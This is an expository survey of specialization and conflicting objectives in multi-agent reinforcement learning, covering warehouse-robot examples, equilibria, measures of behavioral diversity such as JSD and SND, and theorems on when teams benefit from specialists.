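# Specialization and Conflicting Objectives in Multi-Agent Learning

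## Agents, objectives and what they share

Multi-agent learning is the branch of machine learning in which several decision-making programs, called agents, learn from experience while acting in the same system. Researchers use it to train robot fleets, game-playing programs, driving policies and trading software. The agents often specialize, meaning that they settle into different roles. They can also conflict, when a change that helps one agent harms another. Specialization and conflict are easy to confuse because both involve differences between agents.

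Agents with different jobs may still need the same space. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024), a textbook, describes one hundred mobile robots that drive along aisles of storage racks, pick up items and bring them to a work station. Suppose two of these robots have split the racks, with one fetching from the east side and the other from the west. This division of labor works well, but both routes to the work station run through one aisle that is only as wide as a robot.

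Real warehouses have this problem. *CARVS* (Li, Zhao and Zhang, 2026), a paper on route planning, points out that warehouses keep their aisles narrow to fit in more stock, so a robot that stands still while a person loads it can block the others. In some of the paper's simulations, such stops cut the number of tasks that standard planners completed to less than a tenth of those planners' own best. *Dynamic Haven Selection for Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery in Constrained Warehouses* (Hirayama, Yoshida and colleagues, 2026) studies layouts with dead-end work stations, where a robot has few places to wait without obstructing another. Neither paper is about learning, and the building's layout causes the blocking even when the robots have learned nothing.

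### How one agent learns

At each moment an agent receives an observation and chooses an action. Its policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each action given what the agent has observed. After acting, the agent receives a reward, a number that the designer attaches to certain events. In the simulated warehouse of *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), for example, a robot observes the three-by-three square of cells around it and has four actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, and load or unload a shelf. It receives a reward of 1 when it delivers a requested shelf. The robot can pass beneath shelves when it is empty but must keep to the corridors when it is carrying one.

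The return is the sum of an agent's rewards over time. Most formulations multiply a reward that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a delivery a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as a delivery now. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy with a high expected return.

In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, whose behavior depends on adjustable numbers called its parameters, θ. The expected return under those parameters is J(θ). The gradient ∇J(θ) is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises J fastest. A gradient step moves the parameters a little in that direction, from θ to θ + κ∇J(θ), where κ is the learning rate. The learner has to estimate the gradient from its own experience. Roughly, the step makes an action more likely when higher returns than usual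 have followed it.

A learner that improves by small steps can get stuck at a poor solution. Suppose a robot has a single parameter, the spot along a corridor where it parks between orders. It makes six deliveries an hour if it parks at the near end, two in the middle and nine at the far end. A robot that starts close to the near end loses deliveries with every small move toward the middle, so gradient steps keep it there. The near end is a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves. The far end is the global optimum, the best solution overall. This robot gets stuck with no other agent opposing it, so stalling at a poor solution does not by itself show that a system contains conflict.

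### When several agents learn at once

With more than one agent, each agent's return depends on the others' policies, so its best policy can only be defined relative to theirs. The usual substitute for a best policy is the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent could raise its own expected return by changing only its own policy. Formally, Uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) ≤ Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ′, where Uᵢ is the expected return of agent i and π₋ᵢ is the policies of all other agents. Like a local optimum, an equilibrium can be a poor outcome, but it rules out gains from changes of any size, not just small ones, as long as only one agent changes its policy.

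*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives payoffs for the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other. The same payoffs can describe two robots at opposite ends of a narrow aisle. If both drive on, each receives 0. If both give way, each receives 6. If only one drives on, it receives 7 and the other receives 2. Both giving way produces the largest total, 12, but it is not an equilibrium, because either robot could receive 7 by driving on instead. Among deterministic policies, the equilibria are the two outcomes in which one robot drives on and the other gives way. Each robot receives more in the outcome where it drives on.

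Equilibria can also be bad for everybody. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does. So both inform and serve three years, although each would have served only one if both had stayed silent. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) argues more generally that it is not enough for learners to converge to a Nash equilibrium, because Nash equilibria can be arbitrarily bad.

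How much of this trouble arises depends on how the designer assigns rewards. In a common-reward game, all agents receive the same reward. In a mixed-motive game, their rewards partly agree and partly conflict. In a zero-sum game such as chess, one side's gain is the other's loss. The warehouse can be a common-reward or a mixed-motive game. As Albrecht and colleagues describe it, the designer may reward the whole fleet whenever any robot completes an order, or only the robot that completes it. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example with a football team. Players who care only about winning will pass the ball whenever passing is the better choice. If each player is paid for goals scored, some will shoot instead, though goals still help the team. If someone offers a much larger sum to the first player to score an own goal, each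 player's interests are opposed to the team's.

Agents with a common reward share the same best outcome, but *Reinforcement Learning* notes that they may still compete over a shared resource. Two robots that both receive credit for every delivery can still meet head on in a narrow aisle, and they have to coordinate by finding an order of passing that is best for both. They also have to learn from a reward that does not separate their contributions. In an example from Albrecht and colleagues, three robots try to collect items at the same moment and the team receives a reward of 1, although one of the three is too weak to lift anything. Working out which robots earned the reward is the credit assignment problem. Du and colleagues add that this problem can leave some agents idle while teammates do the work.

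A local objective is the quantity that training improves for one agent, or for one part of the training data. The collective objective is the quantity someone uses to judge the whole system. It is often the sum or average of the local objectives, but Du and colleagues mention other choices, including the return of the worst-off agent. In the aisle game, if only one robot gives way, the returns sum to 9 and the worst-off robot gets 2. If both give way, the sum is 12 and the worst-off robot gets 6.

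### Three things agents can share

A shared system is anything that several agents affect. It may be a set of parameters, an environment, or a piece of work they share, and in each case one agent's learning affects another in a different way.

Parameter sharing means training one network from the experience of several agents that all use it. If two robots share a network, a gradient step computed from one robot's experience changes the parameters that control the other, even if the two never meet. Suppose that both reach a junction where they receive identical observations, but one does better by turning right and the other by turning left. Their experience then pushes the same parameters in opposite directions. A common reward does not prevent this, because its gradient is a sum with one term for each agent's use of the network, and those terms can oppose each other. In *Heterogeneity in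 Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Pu and colleagues (2026) treat one network for all agents and a separate network for each as the two extremes, and propose an intermediate method that regroups agents during training.

Agents with separate networks can still share an environment. Now the route runs through what the agents do. From the position of robot 1, the chance that the world moves from state s to state s′ after its action a₁ is

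T₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) π₂(a₂ | s), summed over the actions a₂ of robot 2.

The formula includes π₂, the other robot's policy. If robot 2 learns to occupy the aisle half the time instead of a fifth of the time, "move forward" succeeds less often for robot 1, even though neither robot 1 nor the building has changed. Researchers call this non-stationarity.

In the aisle game, robot 2's learning can reverse the direction in which robot 1 learns, without changing any of robot 1's parameters. Let α be the probability that robot 1 drives on and β the probability that robot 2 does. Robot 1's expected return is 7α(1 − β) + 2(1 − α)β + 6(1 − α)(1 − β), and its slope with respect to α is 1 − 3β. Gradient steps therefore raise α when β is below 1/3 and lower it when β is above 1/3. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, two agents that follow their own gradients at the same time in a game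 with two actions each do not always converge, but when they do, they reach a Nash equilibrium.

The last thing agents may share is a piece of work, such as a codebase or a report. The arrangement of stock in the warehouse is similar, because if the robots choose where to put shelves back, each choice stays in place for the next robot. Strictly speaking, a piece of work is part of the environment, but it merits separate treatment because it preserves what an agent did after that agent has gone, and because people often judge the system by it. One agent's learning affects another through the work it leaves behind. If a programming agent learns to name or structure functions in a new way, the next agent starts from different text, even if its own parameters have not changed and the two agents never run at the same time.

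These cases can occur in any combination. If a fleet of robots runs on one network, drives in one building and rearranges the same shelves, each robot's learning affects the others in all three ways.

### Specialization and divergent optima

Some variables belong to a single agent, such as which racks it visits or the parameters of its own network. Others are shared, such as who may use the aisle at noon, the parameters of a common network, or the layout of the shelves. If x₁ and x₂ are the variables belonging to each of two agents and z is what they share, their local objectives are J₁(x₁, z) and J₂(x₂, z). Specialized agents choose different values of their own variables. Agents have divergent optima when J₁ is highest at one value of z and J₂ at another.

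Agents can specialize without their objectives diverging. For example, suppose one robot serves the eastern racks and another serves the western racks, each with its own network and aisle. They still share an objective if both receive a reward for every delivery that either makes.

Agents' objectives can diverge even when the agents are not specialized. For example, two identical robots can follow the same policy while each is rewarded only for its own deliveries. When both are waiting to enter the same aisle, each gets its highest return by going first.

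The formal literature also defines differences in objective and differences in policy separately. Hu and colleagues sort the differences between agents into five types, two of which matter here. Agents are heterogeneous in objective if their reward functions differ for some state and some combination of actions. They are heterogeneous in policy if they observe different things, have different actions available, or respond differently to some observation. Agents can differ in objective in this sense without their objectives diverging. If one robot receives 2 for every delivery by the fleet and another receives 1, their reward functions differ whenever a delivery is made, but the same shared arrangement is best for both.

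A measure of how differently agents behave does not measure how far their objectives conflict, so the two quantities need separate definitions. They can still affect each other. Giving robots separate roles can keep them from getting in each other's way, but if the robots share one network, it can also require the network to learn two tasks that call for different parameters.

### Three senses of scale

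People who expect conflict to increase as systems grow may mean growth in any of three things, the most obvious being the number of agents. Albrecht and colleagues note that even recent algorithms commonly handle between two and ten agents, and that the number of possible joint actions may rise exponentially with the number of agents. If each robot has four actions, two robots have 16 joint actions, ten have about a million, and a hundred have about 10⁶⁰. Adding agents also means that more policies change at once, which Du and colleagues count among the main difficulties of the field. But they also cite an argument by Joel Leibo and others that a growing population can, under certain conditions, drive agents to explore beyond attractive local optima.

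The task can also grow. The simulated warehouse in *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* ranges from 10 by 11 cells to 16 by 29, more than four times the floor area, and a designer can set its size without changing the number of robots. These two kinds of growth may work against each other, since extra robots crowd the corridors of a small warehouse while extra floor space spreads the same robots out. Finally, the model can grow, meaning that the network or networks that produce the behavior have more parameters, while the number of robots and the warehouse stay the same.

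The question is whether the local objectives must come to conflict, favoring different values of what the agents share, when a designer adds agents, enlarges the task or enlarges the model. Even if conflict is unavoidable in one of these senses of scale, it may be avoidable in the other two. The answer may also depend on whether the agents share parameters, an aisle or a codebase.

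## What specialization is and how it is measured

Specialization is a stable difference between agents in which parts of a task they do. It is distinct from neural heterogeneity, which means that agents have different network parameters. It is also distinct from behavioral diversity, the measured difference between agents' action distributions, whatever causes it. Names in the literature do not always match these definitions. For example, *System Neural Diversity* (Bettini, Shankar and Prorok, 2025) proposes a measure that compares behavior and ignores parameters.

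### Why none of these implies another

Networks with different parameters can behave the same way. Reordering a network's internal units together with their connections changes the list of parameters but none of the outputs. Bettini and colleagues also found that four simulated robots with separate networks learned almost the same policy when they were all sent to the same goal.

Agents with the same parameters can also behave differently, because they receive different observations. In another of their tasks, two identical robots joined by a rigid bar with an off-center weight have to get through a gap in a wall. A single network controlling both robots earned the maximum reward, because the robots' observations contained enough information for it to treat the two ends of the bar differently. Two separate networks earned just as much and lost less reward when the experimenters added noise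 to the observations.

Robots can specialize even while sharing both parameters and policy. Suppose two robots run on one network that always sends each robot to the nearest requested shelf, and each has a work station at its own end of the building. One will serve the eastern racks and the other the western racks as long as the layout stays the same. Yet they respond identically to any observation, and they turn, drive and load in the same proportions. Conversely, two robots can behave differently without specializing. For example, one may spin left and the other right while they wait for orders, although both do the same jobs.

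Specialization is much narrower than what Hu and colleagues call heterogeneity in policy, which agents can have even if their policies differ only on an observation that never arises. They treat differences in equipment separately, and say agents have response transition heterogeneity if the same situation changes their own states differently, as when one robot has a higher top speed. Such differences do not determine which agent takes which role. In one StarCraft battle with three types of unit, the agents' policies became more alike. In battles where all units were of one type, the agents still developed different policies and divided up the roles.

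### Comparing what agents have done

One way to measure specialization is to record what each agent does and compare the totals. In *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025) do this for pairs of agents in a cooking game. They translate the agents' movements into seven kinds of action, such as picking up an onion or serving soup, and calculate what share of each agent's actions each kind makes up. Each agent's shares form a distribution, Pᵢ, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart the distributions are.

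Mieczkowski and colleagues write the divergence as the average distance of each Pᵢ from the team's average distribution, M. An equivalent form, which appears in *Summarising and Comparing Agent Dynamics with Contrastive Spatiotemporal Abstraction* (2022), is easier to calculate by hand:

JSD = H(M) − the average of H(Pᵢ), where H(P) = −Σ P(a) log₂ P(a).

H is the entropy, which is 0 when an agent always takes the same action and grows as its actions become harder to predict. It is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. The JSD is the average amount of information that one action provides about which agent took it. The table shows this calculation for two robots that divide their trips among racks A, B and C.

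| Overlap | Robot 1 (A, B, C) | Robot 2 (A, B, C) | M | H(M) | Average H(Pᵢ) | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | ½, ½, 0 | ½, ½, 0 | ½, ½, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half-overlapping | ½, ½, 0 | 0, ½, ½ | ¼, ½, ¼ | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Disjoint | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | ½, 0, ½ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

JSD values can be unintuitive. If robot 1 makes 90% of its trips to rack A and 10% to rack B, and robot 2 does the reverse, most people would call them highly specialized, but their JSD is only 0.53. The half-overlapping pair has about the same JSD, so the pattern of behavior can't be inferred from the value alone.

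Mieczkowski and colleagues say that the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) of disjoint distributions is 1 for any number of agents. In bits, this is true only for two agents, the number in their experiments. The maximum for N agents is log₂ N, reached when each action identifies which agent took it. For example, four robots with entirely separate jobs have a JSD of 2 bits. Dividing by log₂ N makes the values comparable across teams of different sizes.

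The more familiar Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) would be awkward here because its value depends on which agent comes first. It would also be infinite for the half-overlapping robots, because each visits a rack that the other never does. *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), which compares agents' behavior for a different purpose, gives similar reasons for preferring the JSD, including KL's sensitivity to outcomes with little probability.

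Some researchers instead measure how narrow each agent is. *Individual specialization in multi-task environments with multiagent reinforcement learners* (2019) counts how many times an agent has done each of two tasks and divides the difference between the counts by their sum. *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (2026) uses 1 − H(α)/log R, where H(α) is the entropy of α, an agent's distribution of expertise over R kinds of conditions. An agent with 82% of its expertise in one of four conditions and 6% in each of the others scores about 0.52. These indices apply to one agent at a time, so they don't measure differences between agents. If two robots both serve only rack A, each has the highest possible score, although their JSD is 0.

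### Comparing what agents would do

System Neural Diversity (SND) compares how agents would respond to the same observation. The calculation has three steps.

First, take one observation and two policies. In the tasks that Bettini and colleagues study, a policy outputs a bell curve over each component of a robot's velocity, with means μ and spreads σ. The Wasserstein distance between two such outputs is the least effort needed to reshape one distribution into the other. If the components are independent, it is

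W = √(‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + ‖σ₁ − σ₂‖²).

If one robot drives forward at speed 1 and the other backward at speed 1, with equal spreads, W is 2 whatever the size of the spread. KL is 200 when both spreads are 0.1 and 20,000 when both are 0.01, though an onlooker could hardly tell the two cases apart.

The second step is to average W over many observations. Bettini and colleagues run the team and record what every robot observes. They then calculate both policies' outputs for all these observations, including those that only a third robot received. They use observations from actual runs because a network may respond arbitrarily to inputs unlike any in its training. The average is the behavioral distance d(i, j) between agents i and j.

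Third, average these distances over all pairs of agents:

SND = 2 Σ d(i, j) / (n(n − 1)), with the sum over the pairs i < j of a team of n.

This average has two proven properties. If every pair of agents is the same distance x apart, SND equals x however many agents there are. If the agents instead form c equally large groups, with distance 0 inside a group and x between groups, then SND = x · n(c − 1) / (c(n − 1)). For a given number of groups, this value falls as the team grows, because a larger share of the pairs have the same role. For example, two robots with different roles have an SND of x. Four robots split evenly between those roles form six pairs, four of which have different roles, so their SND is two thirds of x.

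The same paper reports a test with four robots that have separate networks and drive to assigned goals. After training, the pairwise distances between their policies were 0.07 to 0.08 when all four robots had the same goal and 1.38 to 1.49 when each had a different goal. When three robots shared a goal and one had its own, the distances among the three were 0.11 to 0.12, and the fourth was 1.46 to 1.48 from each of them. Averaging over pairs gives an SND of about 0.08 with one goal, 0.8 with two, 1.2 with three and 1.4 with four.

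The robots reached the same reward in every version of the test. Those with four goals had different objectives and very different policies but did as well as those with one goal. This suggests that their objectives hardly conflicted.

SND cannot detect specialization in a team that shares one network, because a policy is at distance 0 from itself and the team's SND is always 0. This applies to the two robots that served different ends of the warehouse with one network. Their JSD would be 1 over racks but 0 over turning, driving and loading, so the choice of actions to count can affect the measured specialization as much as the choice of formula.

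For discrete actions such as "turn left", *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) describes a similar measure, expected action variation. The measure also compares pairs of agents on sampled states, but uses total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two agents' action probabilities.

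### Counting groups, and the problem of one outlier

An older approach measures how many kinds of agents a team has and how evenly the team divides among them. *Hierarchic Social Entropy* (Balch, 2000) groups robots with identical policies and takes the entropy of the group sizes. A team with three robots of one kind and one of another has a simple social entropy of 0.81, while a team split evenly between two kinds has 1. Because this measure treats slight and drastic differences alike, Balch also defines a hierarchic version. It groups robots whose policies differ by at most h, calculates the entropy, and adds up the results over all values of h. Robots that differ more stay in separate groups up to larger values of h, which raises the total.

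Bettini and colleagues compared hierarchic social entropy with SND by adding robots to their navigation task. When each new robot had its own goal, SND fell only from 1.51 to 1.43 as the team grew from two to eight, while hierarchic social entropy rose from 1.51 to 5.21. When the robots were instead divided equally between two goals, SND fell from 1.49 to 0.81, close to the 0.85 given by their formula. Hierarchic social entropy rose slightly, from 1.49 to 1.91. It grows with the number of roles and is not meant to measure how many robots duplicate each one.

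The next table applies the definitions to teams of four agents. Agents in different groups do entirely separate jobs, and their policies are a distance x apart.

| Team of four | JSD (bits) | SND | Hierarchic social entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alike | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three alike, one outlier | 0.81 | 0.50x | 0.81x |
| Two and two | 1 | 0.67x | x |
| All different | 2 | x | 2x |

All of these measures are lower for a team with one outlier than for an even split. That is reasonable for describing the whole team, but in a large team the outlier barely affects the score. If only one robot in a hundred can repair the others, SND is 0.02x and the JSD is 0.08 bits, even if the fleet would stop without that robot. A single average also cannot distinguish one distant robot from many small differences. A team of four in which every pair is 0.5x apart has the same SND as the team of four with one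 outlier. The full table of pairwise distances shows the difference, as it did for the fourth robot in the navigation test.

Another weakness of averaging distances is that the result can rise when a team loses a role. In *A Measure of Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems*, Twu, Mostofi and Egerstedt note that Rao's quadratic entropy, the expected squared distance between two randomly chosen agents, is highest when the whole population belongs to the types that are furthest apart. SND can also favor extremes. Suppose six robots have policies at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line, two at each. Their SND is 1.07. If one robot from the middle pair moves to each end, SND rises to 1.2, although the team now has two roles instead of three. Twu and colleagues propose multiplying the average squared distance by the entropy of the group sizes, so that the number of types counts as well as the distance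 between them.

### Agents that take turns

If two robots swap racks every hour, their JSD is 1 over the hour between swaps but 0 over a day, because each spends half the day at each rack. Whether they are specialized depends on how long a difference must last to count as stable, which the definition leaves open. Researchers can at least see the division of labor and how long it lasts by calculating the JSD over several lengths of time.

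SND avoids this dependence on the length of the record, but it depends on what makes the robots swap. SND is high at every hour if both robots observe a clock and their networks respond to it in opposite ways, but it is 0 throughout if both follow the same rule, such as going to whichever racks the other robot is not serving. Hierarchic social entropy has the same limitation when it uses distances between policies.

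Averaging over time can also hide a brief difference that the team needs. In another task from Bettini and colleagues, a large robot and a small one, joined by a bar, have to pass through a wall with one wide gap and one narrow gap. The robots could not observe their own sizes, so they never got through with a shared network, but they did with separate networks. SND fell as the separate networks trained, because the robots needed to act differently only while lining up with the gaps and learned to act alike the rest of the time.

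### Habits that do not matter

Balch considers two robots that differ only in how they respond to blue objects, in a place with no blue objects. They would seem identical to an observer, so he weights each difference in policy by how often the robots encounter the situation where it occurs. Hu and colleagues include a similar weight in their distance between agents, and SND weights differences implicitly because its observations come from actual runs.

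These weights remove differences that never appear in the agents' behavior, but not a pointless habit that appears all day, such as spinning left or right between orders. SND counts the spinning. A JSD over deliveries excludes it only because the researcher left it off the list of actions.

More diversity also does not always go with better results. Balch trained simulated soccer teams of four robots. When each robot was rewarded only for its own goals, all ten teams ended up as four identical forwards, with an entropy of 0, and lost by an average score of six points to four. When the whole team shared the reward, the robots became forwards, goalies and players in between, with an entropy of 1.5, and won by the same margin. In a task of collecting colored objects, more diverse teams tended to perform worse, with a rank correlation of −0.96 between diversity and performance. The reward scheme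 also varied, so the correlation does not establish that diversity caused the worse results.

For Li, Martinoli and Abu-Mostafa, in *Diversity and Specialization in Collaborative Swarm Systems*, specialization is only the part of diversity that improves performance. Starting with identical robots, they record the team's diversity d and its performance r as the robots learn, and define specialization as

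s = corr(d, r) × d.

If diversity and performance rise together, most of the diversity counts toward s. If they are unrelated, s is 0, and if performance falls as diversity rises, s is negative.

Li and colleagues measured specialization in simulated robots that pull sticks out of the ground. One robot can only pull a stick partway and has to hold it until another arrives to finish the job. Each robot learns how long to wait before giving up. The simulations used four sticks and two to six robots. With five or six robots, one is always free to help, so waiting a long time works for everyone. With four or fewer, long waits can end in deadlock, with each robot holding a different stick. Measured specialization was much lower for five and six robots than for two to four. Li and colleagues also measured diversity, using Balch's social entropy, but it varied less with team size and did not clearly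 show this drop.

The formula separates differences that help performance from those that don't better than the other measures do, but it relies on correlation. Performance usually improves during training, so if robots happen to develop different spinning habits over the same period, diversity and performance rise together and the spinning is measured as specialization by s. Comparing the team with one whose members have to be alike is safer. Li and colleagues also did this, giving every robot the same fixed waiting time and trying a wide range of times. The teams that were free to learn different times almost always pulled out more sticks.

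## Which tasks reward specialization

Whether a team benefits from specialization depends on how well it could do if all its members had to act alike. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) uses this comparison to develop a theory of which rewards favor specialists. The theory covers agents that share one reward and have equal abilities.

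### Dividing effort among tasks

The theory represents a team of N agents working on M tasks with an effort matrix. Each agent has one unit of effort, and the entry rᵢⱼ is the share that agent i gives to task j, so each row adds up to 1. The column aⱼ lists every agent's effort on task j. Effort can stand for whatever the reward depends on, such as troops sent to a battlefield or closeness to a goal.

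Two functions turn the matrix into a reward. An inner aggregator, T, scores each task from its column, and an outer aggregator, U, combines the M scores:

R(A) = U(T₁(a₁), …, T_M(a_M)).

Neither function depends on the order of its inputs, and neither falls when an input rises. If the inner aggregator is the maximum, a task's score is the largest effort any one agent gives it, which suits a job one robot can finish alone, such as finding a lost item. If it is the minimum, the score is the smallest effort any agent gives, which suits a job that needs every agent. If the outer aggregator is the minimum, the team's score equals its lowest task score.

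A team is homogeneous if its rows are all identical. This is stricter than having identical policies, since two robots that follow the same random rule may still choose different tasks. Let R_hom be the best reward a team can earn with identical rows and R_het the best it can earn with any rows. The heterogeneity gain is ΔR = R_het − R_hom. It can't be negative, because the options considered for R_het include identical rows.

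Suppose two robots have to search two aisles. Each aisle's score is the larger of the two robots' shares of effort there (the inner maximum), and the team earns the lower of the two aisle scores (the outer minimum). If each robot searches a different aisle, both aisles score 1 and the team earns 1. If both robots give a share c of their effort to the first aisle and 1 − c to the second, the aisles score c and 1 − c, so the team earns at most 0.5. The gain from specialization is therefore 0.5.

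With the same robots and aisles, the gain from specialization is 0 if the mean replaces the inner maximum as the rule for crediting two robots in one aisle. Each specialist's aisle has one robot at full effort and one at none, so each task scores 0.5 and the team earns 0.5. Identical robots that split their time evenly also earn 0.5.

With an inner maximum and an outer minimum, the gain from specialization across M tasks is (M − 1)/M, since specialists earn 1 and identical agents earn 1/M. Amir and colleagues give this formula without a condition, but it holds only when there are at least as many agents as tasks. With two agents and three tasks, one agent has to cover two tasks, and the best it can do is give half its effort to each. The specialists then earn 1/2 and the identical agents earn 1/3, so the gain is 1/6 instead of 2/3.

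### Uneven efforts and the three theorems

Going beyond single examples requires a way to compare how uneven two lists of efforts are, and majorization provides one. For two lists with equal totals, each sorted from largest to smallest, the first majorizes the second if its first entry is at least as large, its first two entries add up to at least as much, and so on down the list. For instance, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) majorizes (0.4, 0.35, 0.25), because its running totals are 0.7, 0.9 and 1, against 0.4, 0.75 and 1. Some pairs cannot be ranked. For example, (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) has a larger first entry than (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), but its first two entries add up to less.

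A function is Schur-convex if it never falls when a list becomes more uneven in this sense, and Schur-concave if it never rises. The sum of squares is Schur-convex, and it gives 0.54 for the more uneven of the first two lists and 0.345 for the other. The sum of square roots is Schur-concave. A plain sum is both, because it depends only on the total. A function that adds up g(x) over the entries is Schur-convex if g is convex, meaning that it curves upward, and Schur-concave if g is concave.

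Theorem 3.1 applies when there are at least two agents and two tasks, every inner aggregator is strictly Schur-convex, and U rises whenever any one task score rises. The gain is then positive unless identical agents can do their best only by putting all their effort into a single task.

The proof takes the best arrangement for identical agents and concentrates each agent's effort without changing the total on any task. Suppose two agents each give 0.4 to task 1 and 0.6 to task 2, for totals of 0.8 and 1.2. One agent can instead give all its effort to task 2 while the other gives 0.8 to task 1 and 0.2 to task 2. If the inner aggregator is the sum of squares, the score of task 1 rises from 0.32 to 0.64 and that of task 2 from 0.72 to 1.04.

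The exception matters because agents that all put their full effort into one task cannot concentrate it further. If U adds the two sums of squares, two identical agents on one task earn 2, and no other team can earn more, since each agent's squares add up to at most 1. The gain is therefore 0, even though the inner aggregator is strictly Schur-convex. If U adds the square roots of the scores instead, two identical agents earn about 1.41 however they divide their effort, while two specialists earn 2.

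The gain can still be positive when the exception applies. If fourth powers replace the squares and U still adds square roots, identical agents do best on a single task, where they earn about 1.41. Specialists again earn 2.

By Theorem 3.2, if every inner aggregator is Schur-concave, the gain is 0 for any U. Giving every agent the team's average row keeps the total effort on each task the same and spreads it more evenly, so no task score falls and identical agents can match any team.

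By Theorem 3.3, the gain is 0 if the outer aggregator U is strictly Schur-convex and the task scores are never negative, are 0 for tasks that receive no effort, and add up to the same constant C however the agents divide their effort. U is then largest when one task has the whole of C, and identical agents can achieve this by all working on that task.

The constant-sum condition is essential. Suppose the inner aggregator is the maximum and U is the sum of squares, which is strictly Schur-convex. On two tasks, two identical agents earn at most 1, but two specialists earn 2, because specializing raises the sum of the scores from 1 to 2.

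The condition is also very restrictive. With three or more tasks, effort moved from one task must add the same amount whichever task receives it, however much effort that task already has. Every score must then be proportional to the total effort on its task. Theorem 3.2 already covers that case, so Theorem 3.3 adds new cases only when there are exactly two tasks.

### Effort that cannot be split

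Theorem 3.1 does not cover the search of two aisles, because an outer minimum does not rise when only the better-served task improves. Amir and colleagues work out such cases directly for every combination of minimum, mean and maximum, both when agents can divide their effort and when each agent must give all of it to one task. The table shows the gains when there are at least as many agents as tasks, where ⌊N/M⌋ is N/M rounded down.

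| Outer aggregator | Effort | Inner minimum | Inner mean | Inner maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Divisible | 0 | 0 | (M − 1)/M |
| Minimum | Indivisible | 0 | ⌊N/M⌋/N | 1 |
| Mean | Divisible | 0 | 0 | (M − 1)/M |
| Mean | Indivisible | 0 | 0 | (M − 1)/M |
| Maximum | Either | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When agents can't divide their effort between tasks, specialization can produce a gain that Theorem 3.2 would otherwise rule out. Under an inner mean and an outer minimum, identical agents that can split their time do as well as specialists. If they can't split it, they all choose the same task and earn 0, because the other task gets no effort. Giving every agent the team's average allocation no longer works, because that average can require each agent to split its effort.

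Level-based foraging, a standard test in which agents move around a grid collecting food, has the same feature. Each item requires some combined level of skill, and agents must stand together at the item to supply it. If a single agent can collect any item, identical agents all go to the same cell and collect one item per step, while agents that spread out collect one each, up to the number of items. Spreading out helps because each agent can be in only one place at a time. If two agents could each supply half their skill to two items at once, identical agents would collect both.

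In the Colonel Blotto game, several commanders divide their troops among battlefields against a fixed opponent. Only the team's total on each battlefield matters, so one commander sending a hundred soldiers has the same effect as two sending fifty each, and the gain from specialization is 0. Amir and colleagues point out that this would change if troops under different commanders fought less well together, because concentrating one commander's troops on each battlefield could then be worth more.

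### Tests with agents that learn

The theorems concern the best possible teams, which training may not find. Amir and colleagues therefore tested the predictions by training teams whose agents each have their own network and teams whose agents all share one. The empirical gain is the return of the team with separate networks minus the return of the team with a shared network.

The simplest test was a one-step game in which the agents observe nothing and only choose how to allocate their effort among the tasks. With four agents and four tasks, the gains matched the predictions exactly when effort was indivisible and came close when it was divisible. For divisible effort with an inner maximum, the predicted gain was 0.75, and the trained teams reached 0.69 with an outer minimum and 0.72 with an outer mean.

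With eight agents and eight tasks, two combinations gave negative gains where the theory predicts 0. The more negative gain, −0.75, came from combining an inner minimum with an outer maximum, which gives a reward only if all eight agents pick the same task. Agents with separate networks took longer to agree on a task. According to Amir and colleagues, both gains rise to 0 with further training.

The next test, Multi-goal-capture, adds movement. Two agents steer toward two goals, and the simulator calculates each agent's effort from its relative distances to them, so an agent halfway between the goals gives 0.5 to each. With an inner maximum and an outer minimum, the reward is highest when each goal has an agent nearby. Agents with a shared network headed for the midpoint, while those with separate networks went to different goals. The gain was 0.21, compared with 0.12 (standard deviation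 0.09) when the outer aggregator was the mean. The other seven combinations of aggregators gave gains near or below 0.

The theory correctly predicted which two combinations would reward specialization, but it predicted a gain of 0.5 in both, and the measured gains were smaller and unequal. Amir and colleagues attribute the difference between the two gains to how easily a shared network learns. Under the outer minimum, identical agents have a single best response, the midpoint, and rarely find it, whereas under the outer mean they have a range of equally good ones.

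In a game of tag, two trained chasers pursued two escapees among obstacles, and an agent's effort on an escapee was 1 once it had caught that escapee and 0 before. Because catches cannot be split, a gain was predicted for three combinations, and only those three produced one. In a larger version with eight chasers and three escapees, the two tested combinations with a predicted gain produced gains of 1.24 and 0.11, but the standard deviations were about half and three quarters as large as the gains, respectively. Amir and colleagues report that the theory's predictions also held in a football drill in which one agent has to score while the other blocks an opponent, even though the aggregated reward was only part of what the team received.

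Each of these results depends on what the agents can observe. When agents with a shared network could sense each other, they learned to act differently, and the empirical gain disappeared. Because the theory compares ways of behaving while the experiments compare ways of building networks, an empirical gain of 0 may mean either that specialists don't help or that agents sharing a network have already learned to specialize.

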